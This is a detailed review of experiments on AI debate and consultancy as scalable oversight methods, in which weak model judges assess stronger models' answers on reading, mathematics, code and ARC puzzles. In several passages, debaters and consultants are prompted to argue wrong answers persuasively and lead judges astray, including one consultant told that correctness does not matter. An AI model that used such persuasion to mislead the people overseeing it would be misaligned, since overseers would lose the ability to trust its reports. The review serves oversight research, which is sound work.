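Debates and consultancies both had three rounds. In each round of a debate, a debater wrote four versions of its argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. In a consultancy, the judge asked questions between rounds. Debaters and consultants had the same limit of 150 words per turn, so a judge read about twice as much argument in a debate. Earlier experimenters had avoided this difference by doubling the consultant's word limit. The extra text probably does not explain debate's advantage, since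 Kenton and colleagues found no significant change when they cut both formats from three rounds to one.

The choice of wrong answers may also have made the tasks without a hidden text too easy. For most multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers paired the right answer with a random wrong one, but for QuALITY they used the most tempting wrong answer. A judge can more easily reject a random wrong answer without help, so debate has less to add.

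### What debate added

When the article was hidden from them, three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than with either consultancy or no help. The fourth, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than with no help. The QuALITY result therefore held for new tasks and a different set of models. But every judge did best when it was given the article, so debate is better kept for cases where that isn't possible, for example because there is too much to read.

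On the visible tasks, debate's advantage over an unaided judge mostly disappeared.

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, article hidden | Debate compared with no help, everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative about oversight, because they think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters. The case for debate across a capability gap therefore depends on one significant result from two judges, and its p-value of 0.037 would be fairly weak evidence even from a single test. Kenton and colleagues describe the benefit as small or absent.

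The effect of the hidden text is clearest in the results for Gemini Pro 1.5. The debaters and the judge were the same model in both columns, but debate helped when the judge lacked the article and hurt when it could see everything. A judge that can already answer most questions has little to gain from a debate, and every debate exposes it to a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. The questions in the two columns differ, so some of the contrast may come from the subject matter.

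Debate looks much better when compared with assigned consultancy. The earlier evidence that debate beats consultancy came from QuALITY, and Kenton and colleagues found the same on visible questions. On the picture questions, consultancy also had the lowest accuracy, while debate and no help did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). The paper reports debate's lead over consultancy on the picture questions as statistically significant in the main text but as not significant in an appendix note.

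However, consultancy, in which the consultant was wrong half the time, is a weak baseline on these tasks. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were more accurate unaided than with debate, and more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

Consultants do not always mislead the judge. In one published example from TruthfulQA, the consultant had to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant eventually named Handtalk, a program from the 1990s, but could not name the player, and the judge correctly chose the other answer, 2016. Because there was no article to quote from, the judge could rely only on its own knowledge and the consultant's evasiveness.

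### The same science questions with and without an explanation

GPQA appears among both the hidden-text and the visible tasks, which makes it the study's closest thing to a matched pair. In both versions, a judge in a debate sees the question, two answers and the debaters' arguments. In the hidden-text version, the debaters also have an expert's explanation of the right answer. The comparison therefore measures the effect of giving the debaters more information, not of taking information away from the judge.

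The explanation tells the debaters which answer is right and why. In the original version they may not know, which was the problem Khan and colleagues had run into when they tried GPQA. The explanation also favours the debater with the right answer, because the other debater has to quote from a document written to justify that answer, whereas a story usually contains something that a debater with a wrong answer can use. The judge can also rely on the quotations, because a program checks them against the expert's text, while the original version has no quotations to check.

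For these reasons, debate should work better with the explanation, even if the judge is no better at following an argument about physics. A better-matched experiment would give the debaters the same material both times and change only whether the judge could read it. Kenton and colleagues did not run that experiment, since their judges answered without a debate when they received the article.

The pair also shows how an experimenter can turn a capability gap into an information gap. Ordinarily, a judge that can't solve a graduate chemistry problem needs reasoning that it can't produce. Once an expert has written that reasoning down and the experimenter has hidden it, the judge is missing only a document that is known to be reliable. This works because human experts can solve GPQA questions, and nobody could write the explanation for a problem that no expert can solve.

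Kenton and colleagues draw their conclusions from the groups of tasks, not from this pair. Each version has only 128 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and comparing the two versions could reveal only a large difference.

### Letting the AI choose its answer

The results above come from debates and consultancies with assigned answers. Kenton and colleagues also examined open consultancy and open debate, in which the AI defends the answer it chooses and, in a debate, an opponent argues the other side. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then reused the existing sessions in which its assigned answer matched its choice. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the visible text questions and 71% of the picture questions.

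In open consultancy, the judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge sided with the AI's choice less often. This made the judge slightly less accurate when the AI had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly.

Being much better at catching errors did not make the judge more accurate overall. With a hidden article, open consultancy gave higher accuracy than open debate. On the visible and picture questions, the two were roughly equal for the strongest judge, although the conference version of the paper, by Kenton and colleagues, adds that weaker judges were less accurate with open debate. The reason is that the AI is usually right. If p is the share of questions on which it chooses correctly:

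judge accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

The AI was right on 84% of the visible text questions (p = 0.84), so each percentage point lost when it was right cancelled more than five points gained when it was wrong (0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25). The ratio was more than seven to one when the article was hidden.

Overall accuracy can therefore hide a difference between judges. Suppose one judge agrees with the AI 90% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong. This judge's accuracy on the visible questions would be 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 10%, or about 77%. Suppose another agrees 80% of the time when the AI is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. This judge's accuracy would be 0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 60%, also about 77%. But only the second judge's approval is evidence that an answer is correct. If developers used the first judge's verdicts as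 a reward, training would reinforce the model's mistakes as strongly as its correct answers.

For this reason, Kenton and colleagues count the results as favourable to open debate. Noticing when the stronger model is wrong is perhaps the most important thing a weak judge can do in training. But the judge also rejects more correct answers, and we can't tell from these experiments how that would affect a model in training. Part of the problem may be that the second debater has to attack the AI's answer even when it would have given the same one. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing a version in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may agree.

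The open format also revealed a weakness in assigned consultancy. Judges were worse at spotting a wrong answer that the consultant had chosen than one it had been assigned. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because questions that fool the strong model are harder than average. An overseer most needs to catch the errors that the strong model would make by itself, and assigned consultancy contains few of them.

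### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues had found that judges on QuALITY became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues repeated this test across their tasks with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5, one of which used the best of four arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged the debaters' opening statements in 512 pairings, and Kenton and colleagues used the verdicts to calculate an Elo rating for each debater.

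When the article was hidden from the judge, higher-rated debaters again led to higher accuracy. On tasks without a hidden text, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and the judge's accuracy changed little from one debater to another. Kenton and colleagues think the difference may be because a judge who can't see the article depends more on what the debaters write. Overall, they found a smaller and less consistent improvement than Khan and colleagues did, and they doubt that the QuALITY result applies reliably to other tasks.

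The right answer was easier to defend than the wrong one for all five debaters, especially on the visible tasks. This advantage grew slightly with the debater's rating when an article was hidden, but showed no clear trend on the visible tasks. If better debaters improve equally at defending right and wrong answers, the judge gains nothing from their extra skill.

However, the test was not a good one for capability gaps, because the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, was at least as strong as every debater and might not have needed their help on questions without a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge and got broadly similar results, which makes this less of a concern. Both Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest, possibly because they preferred the writing of models from their own family.

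### Where judges went wrong

To find out why debates failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged on questions without a hidden text. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, the logic task. In 11 of these, the judge had made a logical error. Often the debater with the right answer had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge still did not recognise it.

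The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA and had more varied problems. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer found an interpretation that supported it. In two cases the debater with the right answer argued badly, and in two more the judge overlooked part of the question. In another the judge made a logical error, and the last question could not be settled without outside evidence.

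On QuALITY, by contrast, Khan and colleagues found that most failed debates involved a debater overlooking or misusing evidence. When a text is hidden, the debaters mainly have to find the right passage, which the judge can usually understand. Success depends more on how well the judge follows the reasoning when nothing is hidden. The comparison is rough, because the judges on QuALITY were people and the sample of 24 came from two tasks.

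The judges in the main experiments stated only their answer by default. When Kenton and colleagues asked them to reason step by step first, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. The researchers suspect that weak judges who write out their own reasoning pay less attention to the debaters' reasoning, which may be better. Khan and colleagues had earlier found a related result on QuALITY when they trained GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from debates between people. The model became a better judge when it learned to predict the right answer but a worse one when it learned to imitate the human judges' reasoning.

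Other changes to the format made little difference:

- Six worked examples did not make the judges significantly more accurate.
- It didn't matter whether the debaters wrote at the same time or took turns.
- Choosing the best of four arguments made the debaters more persuasive but did not noticeably improve the judge's accuracy.
- Debates with one round were as useful as debates with three, so the rebuttals seem to have added little. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later study of code and logic problems, also found that removing the rebuttal rounds hardly changed the results.

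Judges often favoured an answer because of its position, first or second, and did so more in debates than in the other formats. Randomising the order prevented this from distorting the average accuracy.

### How the researchers interpret the weak results

Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic about debate and give two reasons why their results may understate how well it works. The first is that judging a debate is probably less familiar to language models than answering questions directly. Developers train models to answer questions, and choose training methods partly by how well the resulting models do on question-answering benchmarks. The comparison may therefore favour the unaided judge. They suggest training judges on debates.

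Two results offer some support for this. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, training on the right answers brought GPT-3.5 up to the level of Claude 2.1, a stronger judge. Radhakrishnan had earlier found that training the judge nearly doubled the benefit of reading debates. But both results come from QuALITY, where the judge could not see the story. On tasks with no hidden text, training might only make the judge better at answering the questions itself.

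Their second reason is that debate is meant for training AI, and they only prompted existing models. In theory, debate produces accurate verdicts only after the debaters have finished training on the judge's decisions. Trained debaters might make better use of later rounds. This is a fair defence, but the same experiments contain some evidence against it. Choosing the best of several arguments is a rough substitute for training, and it did not improve accuracy, which the researchers call "a mildly negative sign". Members of the same group tested the training claim directly in 2026, on mathematics problems.

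The study also has limits that could bias the results in either direction. It used no human judges, and Kenton and colleagues are unsure whether people could follow and assess a superhuman AI's arguments. As in the QuALITY experiments, the debaters' training in honesty may have made debate look safer than it is.

All the models are now several generations old. A current model used as the weak judge would be much less likely to lose track of a chain of "is" and "is not", so the failures on logic questions may no longer be typical. But a better judge can also answer more of the questions with no hidden text alone, especially in grade-school mathematics, so debate has less to add.

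## Grade-school mathematics, where the judge can solve the problem itself

One of the nine tasks in the comparison by Kenton and colleagues used grade-school word problems from GSM8K, a public collection in which each answer is a single number. A judge who can do the arithmetic doesn't need the debaters' help. Debate has done poorly on such problems, but it is hard to tell whether this is because of debate itself or the kind of problem.

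### A replication with 100 problems

In 2024, three researchers repeated part of the comparison on 100 GSM8K problems. For each problem, they generated a wrong answer with a worked solution, so the judge had to choose between two answers. They measured how accurate the judge was on its own, with a consultant, and after a debate in which each side spoke once.

Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o served as judges. These four models also argued, as did Llama 2 13B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

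Debate did not consistently beat the unaided judge, and it was only slightly better than consultancy. The researchers also had the seven debaters play each other and calculated Elo ratings by the same method as Kenton and colleagues. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate, although they had done so on questions about stories hidden from the judges.

The ratings partly reflected which family a model belonged to. As a judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with itself as a debater, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger Llama 2 13B. Both OpenAI judges ranked Llama 2 7B last among the debaters, and neither Llama judge did. If judges favor a familiar style, a debater can get a high rating without arguing any better, and there is less reason to expect ratings to track accuracy.

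Many of the pairings also lacked the capability gap that oversight is meant to address. When GPT-4o judged a debate between small Llama models, it was the strongest model involved. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proves, under its own assumptions, that advice is guaranteed to help only if at least one adviser is more capable than the judge. A null result is to be expected when the judge is much more capable than the debaters.

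### How much could debate have added?

A toy model shows how much a judge's own ability can hide. It is an illustration, not a description of any experiment. Suppose the judge can solve a share *s* of the questions alone and guesses on the rest, getting half of them right. After a debate, it gets a share *t* of those remaining questions right. But the debate also talks it out of a share *d* of the answers it had worked out correctly. Then:

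unaided accuracy = s + 0.5 × (1 − s)

accuracy after debate = s × (1 − d) + t × (1 − s)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from debate:

gain = (1 − s)(t − 0.5) − s × d

A convenient value for *t* is 0.76, the accuracy of the model judge that Khan and colleagues tested with debates about hidden stories. That judge scored 48% unaided, so it could solve almost nothing alone, and nearly all of its accuracy came from the debates.

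| Share solved alone (s) | Share talked out of (d) | Unaided | After debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 76% | +26 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 75% | 88% | +13 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 95% | 97.6% | +2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% | 93.1% | −1.9 |

In each of the first three rows, the debate closes 52% of the distance between the unaided judge's score and a perfect score. The gain still falls from 26 points to 2.6, because the judge needs help with only a tenth of the questions.

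An experiment of the usual size would probably miss a gain of 2.6 points. With two independent samples of 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues used for each task, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so the gain is only about one standard error. Using the same questions in both conditions reduces the standard error to about 2.0 points if the judge's guesses are independent of what happens in the debate. With independent samples, each would need around 420 questions for the gain to reach two standard errors.

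The last row shows what share of its correct answers debate can make the judge abandon before overall accuracy falls. The share is about 3% when the judge can solve 90% of the questions on its own, and 26% when it can solve only half.

A null result on easy, visible problems may therefore show only that the judge needed no help, so it is weak evidence about whether debate would help a judge who did. The same result could also reflect a genuine failure, since the judge cannot make use of the debate if *t* is close to 0.5.

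The unaided score helps distinguish these explanations. Debate could add almost nothing to an unaided score of 95%, but it could have raised a score of 55% substantially and didn't. In the 2024 replication, the first explanation fits GPT-4o better than Llama 2 7B, which was far worse at arithmetic and may have been unable to follow the arguments. Averaging over the four judges would hide this difference.

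The model may overestimate the gains from debate because it uses the same *t* however many questions the judge can solve. The questions a good judge can't solve are likely to be the hardest ones, and debaters may find those harder to explain or may not know the answer themselves. Real gains on the last tenth of the questions could therefore be smaller than 2.6 points.

### Do judges really solve the problem themselves?

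Models have been able to solve most GSM8K problems for some time. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) gave 400 of these problems to GPT-4 and GPT-5, which solved 94.9% and 97.4% of them. A judge that solves 95% of the problems and guesses between two answers on the rest will score 97.5% on average, so even a perfect debate could add only 2.5 percentage points.

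Both models did much worse when Zhang and colleagues gave them someone else's solution and asked for the first wrong step. When the solution contained an error, they correctly identified that step only about 5% of the time. This probably understates their ability, since in one published example GPT-4 described the mistake that the human annotators had marked but gave the number of the next step. But a judge choosing between two final numbers can solve the problem itself and pick the answer that matches, so it doesn't need to find the faulty step.

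*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Six models answered questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and people with finance degrees marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then graded the same answers. If a model judges by solving the problem first, it should grade accurately only when it knows the answer.

Most of the models agreed more with the human graders on questions they had answered correctly themselves. GPT-4o's agreement score was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on those it had got wrong. For Llama 3.3 70B, the scores were 0.62 and 0.21. The exception was Yi 1.5 34B, a weaker judge, which scored 0.23 on the questions it could answer and 0.26 on those it couldn't.

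Krumdick and colleagues also gave the graders a reference answer. On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its agreement with people rose from 0.21 without a reference to 0.67 with one written by a person, but only to 0.24 with one it had written itself. Even the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more closely with human-written references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. A correct reference has much the same effect as the expert's explanations for the GPQA science questions.

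Solving a problem and judging solutions to it are slightly different skills. *JudgeBench* (2024) compared how often models solved a problem with how often they picked the correct one of two solutions, and the two rates were close overall. Models were better at solving than judging in coding, but better at judging in mathematics. The advantage in mathematics is partly because a judge can get 50% by guessing. The two answers may also help the judge catch its own errors, since if its working leads to a third number, it must have made a mistake and can try again.

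The toy model is also wrong to assume that a judge who can't solve a problem simply guesses. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined eight models as judges of mathematical reasoning and found that they tended to prefer the stronger model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Simple linguistic features, such as the order of parts of speech, were enough to predict 70% of the judges' decisions.

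When researchers measure accuracy, two copies of one model usually debate each other, so their writing styles are similar and give the judge little information. In a tournament between different models, style can decide who wins. The Elo ratings in the 2024 replication came from such a tournament, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the ratings' failure to track accuracy.

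### Why losing to an unaided judge still matters

The judge's skill at mathematics does not excuse every poor result for debate, because a developer who can get the same accuracy by asking the judge directly has no reason to run a debate. Kenton and colleagues remain hopeful about debate, but they describe improving on direct answering as a key challenge for future evaluations.

The unaided judge is also the right baseline for measuring harm. If a judge answers a question correctly alone but incorrectly after reading a debate, the cause is the debate or how the judge handles it, not the choice of question. The same weakness would presumably be worse on problems where the judge is less confident. In the nine-task comparison, Gemini Pro 1.5 became less accurate on visible questions when it read debates. The ease of the questions can explain why there was so little improvement to offset this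 loss, but not the loss itself.

Researchers could record the judge's answers before and after debate, then report separately how many mistakes debate corrects and how many it introduces. Average accuracy is the same whether debate changes no answers or corrects ten mistakes and introduces ten others, but in the second case debate could be worth improving.

If researchers ask the judge each question once and keep only those it got wrong, its unaided score on that set is 0% by construction. But some of the wrong answers were unlucky guesses between two options, and the judge would get many of those questions right if asked again, even without a debate. The researchers therefore need to choose the questions using one set of answers and measure the unaided baseline with another.

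Another solution is to use problems that the judge can't solve. For example, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests its judges on expert-level questions, including GPQA. Some later experiments keep the easier problems but stop the judge from working them out.

### A calculator for the debaters only

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, who ran the 2024 replication, used GSM8K again in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), this time with a different kind of gap. They gave some of the debaters and consultants a calculator but gave the judge none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku argued both with and without the calculator. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, argued only without it because its tool calls were unreliable. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which was told to reply only with the symbol of the answer it chose,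 so it could not write out a calculation.

They also changed what they measured, because a judge who always agrees with a usually truthful AI will be accurate without overseeing anything. On a sample of GSM8K problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time.

They instead ask how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. Their measure is the agent score difference:

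agent score difference = log(probability the judge gives the right answer when an AI argues for it) − log(probability the judge gives the wrong answer when an AI argues for it)

If the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing an AI defend it, and gives the wrong answer 0.6 after hearing an AI defend that, the difference in log probability is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives each answer a probability of 1 after hearing it defended, so the difference is zero and the AI has no incentive to be truthful.

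The measure makes the unaided judge a clearer baseline. An AI rewarded according to the judge's unaided opinion does best by agreeing with the judge, which amounts to training it on the judge's own answers. If debate cannot beat this baseline, it gives the AI no stronger incentive to tell the truth than training on those answers would.

For their results, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score, which avoids infinite values. The maximum score is 2, and 0 means that truth has no advantage.

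| Format | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 1.235 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.229 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 |

All four versions of debate beat the unaided judge. It made no significant difference whether the debaters took two turns or four, or whether they spoke at the same time or one after the other.

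The lead is easier to interpret as a probability. For an unaided judge, and for debates in which both sides speak at once, the difference equals 4p − 2, where *p* is the average probability the judge gives the right answer. That average is 81% for the unaided judge and 86% for the best debate score. An improvement of five percentage points is modest for an experiment with one judge and 100 questions, and the researchers recommend larger samples.

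This judge scored 81% unaided, so it also needed more help than one that can solve nearly everything. If we treat the probability as accuracy, the toy model gives *s* = 0.62. With *t* at 0.76 and no correct answers lost, debate should have added about ten points. It added half that, so either these debates helped less than those about hidden stories, or they led the judge to wrong answers on some problems it would otherwise have got right.

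Consultancy did far worse than a single argument that the judge could not question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking to the AI makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had more ruthless instructions, which could account for part of the drop. Their prompt stated that their only goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. The AIs making a single argument had the debaters' prompt, which said to expect an opponent.

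The paper also reports that debates between more capable AIs favoured the truth more strongly, whereas the 2024 replication found no such trend on GSM8K. The results are hard to compare because the two studies measured capability differently. The 2024 ratings came from contests between different models, while the later experiment defined an AI's capability as the score it could expect from the judge if it leaned towards whichever answer would score higher. When two copies of a model debate each other, this capability score and the advantage of telling the truth both come from the same judge's probabilities, so some of the correlation may result from how they are calculated. There were also only five debaters, counting the versions with and without a calculator separately.

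The experiment doesn't show whether having a calculator made debaters more persuasive or the judge more accurate, because the paper gives no separate results for debaters with and without one. Debaters also had little use for the calculator because of how the wrong answers were chosen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these answers and was told to avoid arithmetic slips, since debaters with calculators would be unlikely to make them. It was told to look instead for misunderstandings, such as subtracting the wrong number or misreading "4 more than last time".

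In the earlier baker problem, for example, one debater calculates that 252 ÷ 6 = 42, and the other that 84 ÷ 6 = 14. The judge can check both with a calculator, but still has to understand the question well enough to recognise that 252 is the number of rolls sold and 84 the number left.

On problems like these, a tool gap is mostly like missing skill. If the wrong answer had been 13 because of an error in dividing 84 by 6, a reliable calculator would have settled the matter, and the gap would have been like missing information. Researchers could test this directly by giving the judge the same calculator and measuring how much of its disadvantage disappears.

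Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest web search, running code and formal verification as tools for future experiments. These would probably fall at different points between an information gap and a capability gap. A search result can supply a missing fact, but a judge may not know whether a program tests the right thing. In formal verification, a proof checker can confirm every step of an argument the judge can't follow, but the judge must still decide whether the proven theorem matches the question.

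## Harder code, puzzles and mathematics, where a critic checks a visible answer

As the toy model of re-solving showed, a judge who can solve nearly every problem alone has little to gain from a debate. Elasky and colleagues therefore looked for problems that weak judges often get wrong but a computer can grade. They used proposer-critic debate with nothing hidden from the judge, and the critic was a copy of the stronger model that had written the solution. The critic sometimes helped the judge a great deal, which debate had rarely done before when the judge could see everything. It is less clear whether the judges tested the critic's arguments or simply adopted its opinion.

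### An unsuccessful first attempt

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published mostly negative results from an earlier version of the experiment. They used visual puzzles from ARC-AGI and Python programming tasks from BigCodeBench+, their repaired version of a public benchmark. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. In some sessions a critic assessed one proposer's solution, and in others two proposers each defended their own. No model had an assigned position, so the judge could rule that both proposers were right or both were wrong.

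The researchers compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions: two datasets, two model families, one or two proposers, and speeches chosen from one attempt or four. Judges were less accurate with debate in 11 conditions, about equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. In nearly every condition, they did at least as well when they saw the solutions without any speeches.

Debate did the most harm when both proposers were wrong. In these cases on the programming tasks, the judge, GPT-5-nano, reached the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after two separate consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other concludes that one of them must be right. Debate between two proposers changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the solutions, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

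Elasky and colleagues later put much of the blame on the benchmark. A program can follow the written instructions and still fail a faulty test, in which case a judge who approves it is marked wrong. One task asked for a series covering every day between two dates, inclusive. For 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. The team reviewed all 1,140 tasks in the original benchmark and found problems in 646. Faulty tests probably don't explain everything, though. The February experiments already used a partly repaired version, and GPT-5-nano approved 39% of wrong solutions in consultancy but 90% after debates between two proposers, even though the same tests applied to both.

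### Harder problems and a different score

For the main study, the team dropped the second proposer, because debaters who were judged only on their own solutions had no reason to engage with each other. They also moved to harder problems of three kinds:

- **CodeContests+** has problems from programming competitions, of which the team used 976. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests.
- **ARC-AGI-2** has 120 visual puzzles in the set the team used. Each shows several pairs of coloured grids, with the same rule turning the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.
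- **Olympiad-level mathematics**, which the team added in June 2026, comes from three collections with more than 700 usable problems in total. The team assembled one of them from recent competitions so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training.

The team at first left out mathematics because a computer marks only the final answer, and models often reached the right one through bad reasoning. In one trial, the proposer assumed without proof that a sequence was the best possible, the critic accepted this, and the final number was correct anyway. A judge who noticed the gap and rejected the solution would have been marked wrong. The original version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's post about the study, called such problems a "near miss" as a test of debate. The mathematics results are therefore weaker evidence of how well judges follow an argument.

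The critic can agree with the solution, unlike the second debater in the open debates of Kenton and colleagues. Two rounds of speeches follow the critic's first statement. The main baseline is open consultancy, which uses the same solution but has no critic. In a simpler baseline, the judge sees only the problem and the solution.

To avoid rewarding a judge who approves everything, the researchers report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. For wrong solutions, the calculation is:

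precision = share of the judge's rejections that are deserved

recall = share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for right solutions uses approvals in place of rejections. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, and a perfect judge scores 1. Suppose 60.8% of solutions are right and a judge approves every solution. Its accuracy is 60.8% and its F1 for right solutions is 0.756, but its F1 for wrong solutions is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

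### Where debate helped

The table combines the paper's solve rates with the scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which gives no solve rates for mathematics. The last three columns show macro-F1. Qwen models come from Alibaba and gpt-oss models from OpenAI, and the numbers in their names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
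|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
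| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | – | – | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | – | – | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | – | – | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings in the paper, and in five of eight with mathematics included. The post also counts five successes but mentions only two pairings without a benefit, when there are three: gpt-oss on code, the smaller Qwen pair on code, and the same Qwen pair on mathematics.

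The count is lower if the baseline is a judge who sees only the solution. Three pairings still gain 15 to 19 points from debate, and the larger Qwen pair gains about 5 on mathematics. But gpt-oss gains nothing on mathematics, where debate looks useful only in comparison with the consultant, whose one-sided defence lowered the judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682.

In the paper's three successful pairings, the critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved a solution on 18.3% of all puzzles after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. Wrongful rejections stayed rare and would do less harm in training, because they only withhold a reward.

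The extra computation does not seem to be the reason, at least on code. When the researchers gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, the larger Qwen pair did not improve significantly and the smaller pair did worse.

### Checking a puzzle without being able to solve it

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but even without speeches, its verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro's solution was right 75.8% of the time. Approving every solution would have made it right 62.5% of the time. If it could judge only by solving the puzzle and comparing answers, it would have approved at most 12.5% of the solutions and rejected most of the correct ones, so it would have been right about half the time.

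A model that cannot solve a problem may therefore still be able to check a solution. To solve an ARC puzzle, a model has to find the rule among a huge number of possibilities, but it can check a solution by testing one rule against the examples.

When the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, saw only the finished grid, it wrongly rejected 10.8% of all solutions and wrongly approved 13.3%. In consultancy, where the proposer also explained its rule, wrongful rejections fell to 0.8% but wrongful approvals rose to 18.3%. The explanation helped the judge recognise right solutions but also made wrong ones more convincing. Adding a critic reduced wrongful approvals to 8.3% without causing any wrongful rejections.

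A model that is better at solving puzzles is not always better at checking solutions. Opus 4.5 solved more than twice as many puzzles as Gemini 3 Flash, but when it was shown only the solution, it judged correctly just 63% of the time, barely better than approving every solution.

Accuracy scores can make checking look easier than it is, because a model that approved all its own solutions would already score its solve rate. Only accuracy above that rate counts as checking. In all five of the paper's pairings, the stronger model was better at assessing its own solutions (76% to 91% right) than at producing them (60% to 74%). The same caution applies to *Hard2Verify* (2025), in which three models wrote solutions to frontier mathematics problems and consistently assessed a higher share of steps correctly than they had got right.

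Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, avoided this problem by measuring approvals of right answers and rejections of wrong ones separately. They had 15 models check one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. Models approved right answers more often on easier problems, but a problem's difficulty had no clear link to how often they caught wrong answers. That depended more on which model had made the mistake, because stronger models' errors were harder to detect. A checker's accuracy rose steadily with its own problem-solving ability only on problems of medium difficulty.

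These results are more encouraging for small capability gaps than for large ones. A weak judge may recognise solutions it could not have produced, but as the stronger model improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to catch.

### What the critic must add

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone, and the judge tests what the critic says instead of summarising it as testimony.

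The next table shows plain accuracy in both conditions, calculated from the paper's error rates. The critic is accurate when it agrees with a right solution or disagrees with a wrong one. The last two columns show how often the judge's correct verdicts followed its own checking.

| Pairing | Judge, solution only | Critic | Judge, debate | Own checking, consultancy | Own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
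| Gemini, puzzles | 75.8% | 90.9% | 91.7% | 88% | 91% |
| Opus, puzzles | 63.0% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Larger Qwen pair, code | 78.3% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss, code | 83.3% | 79.8% | 83.1% | 82% | 31% |
| Smaller Qwen pair, code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 67% | 53% |

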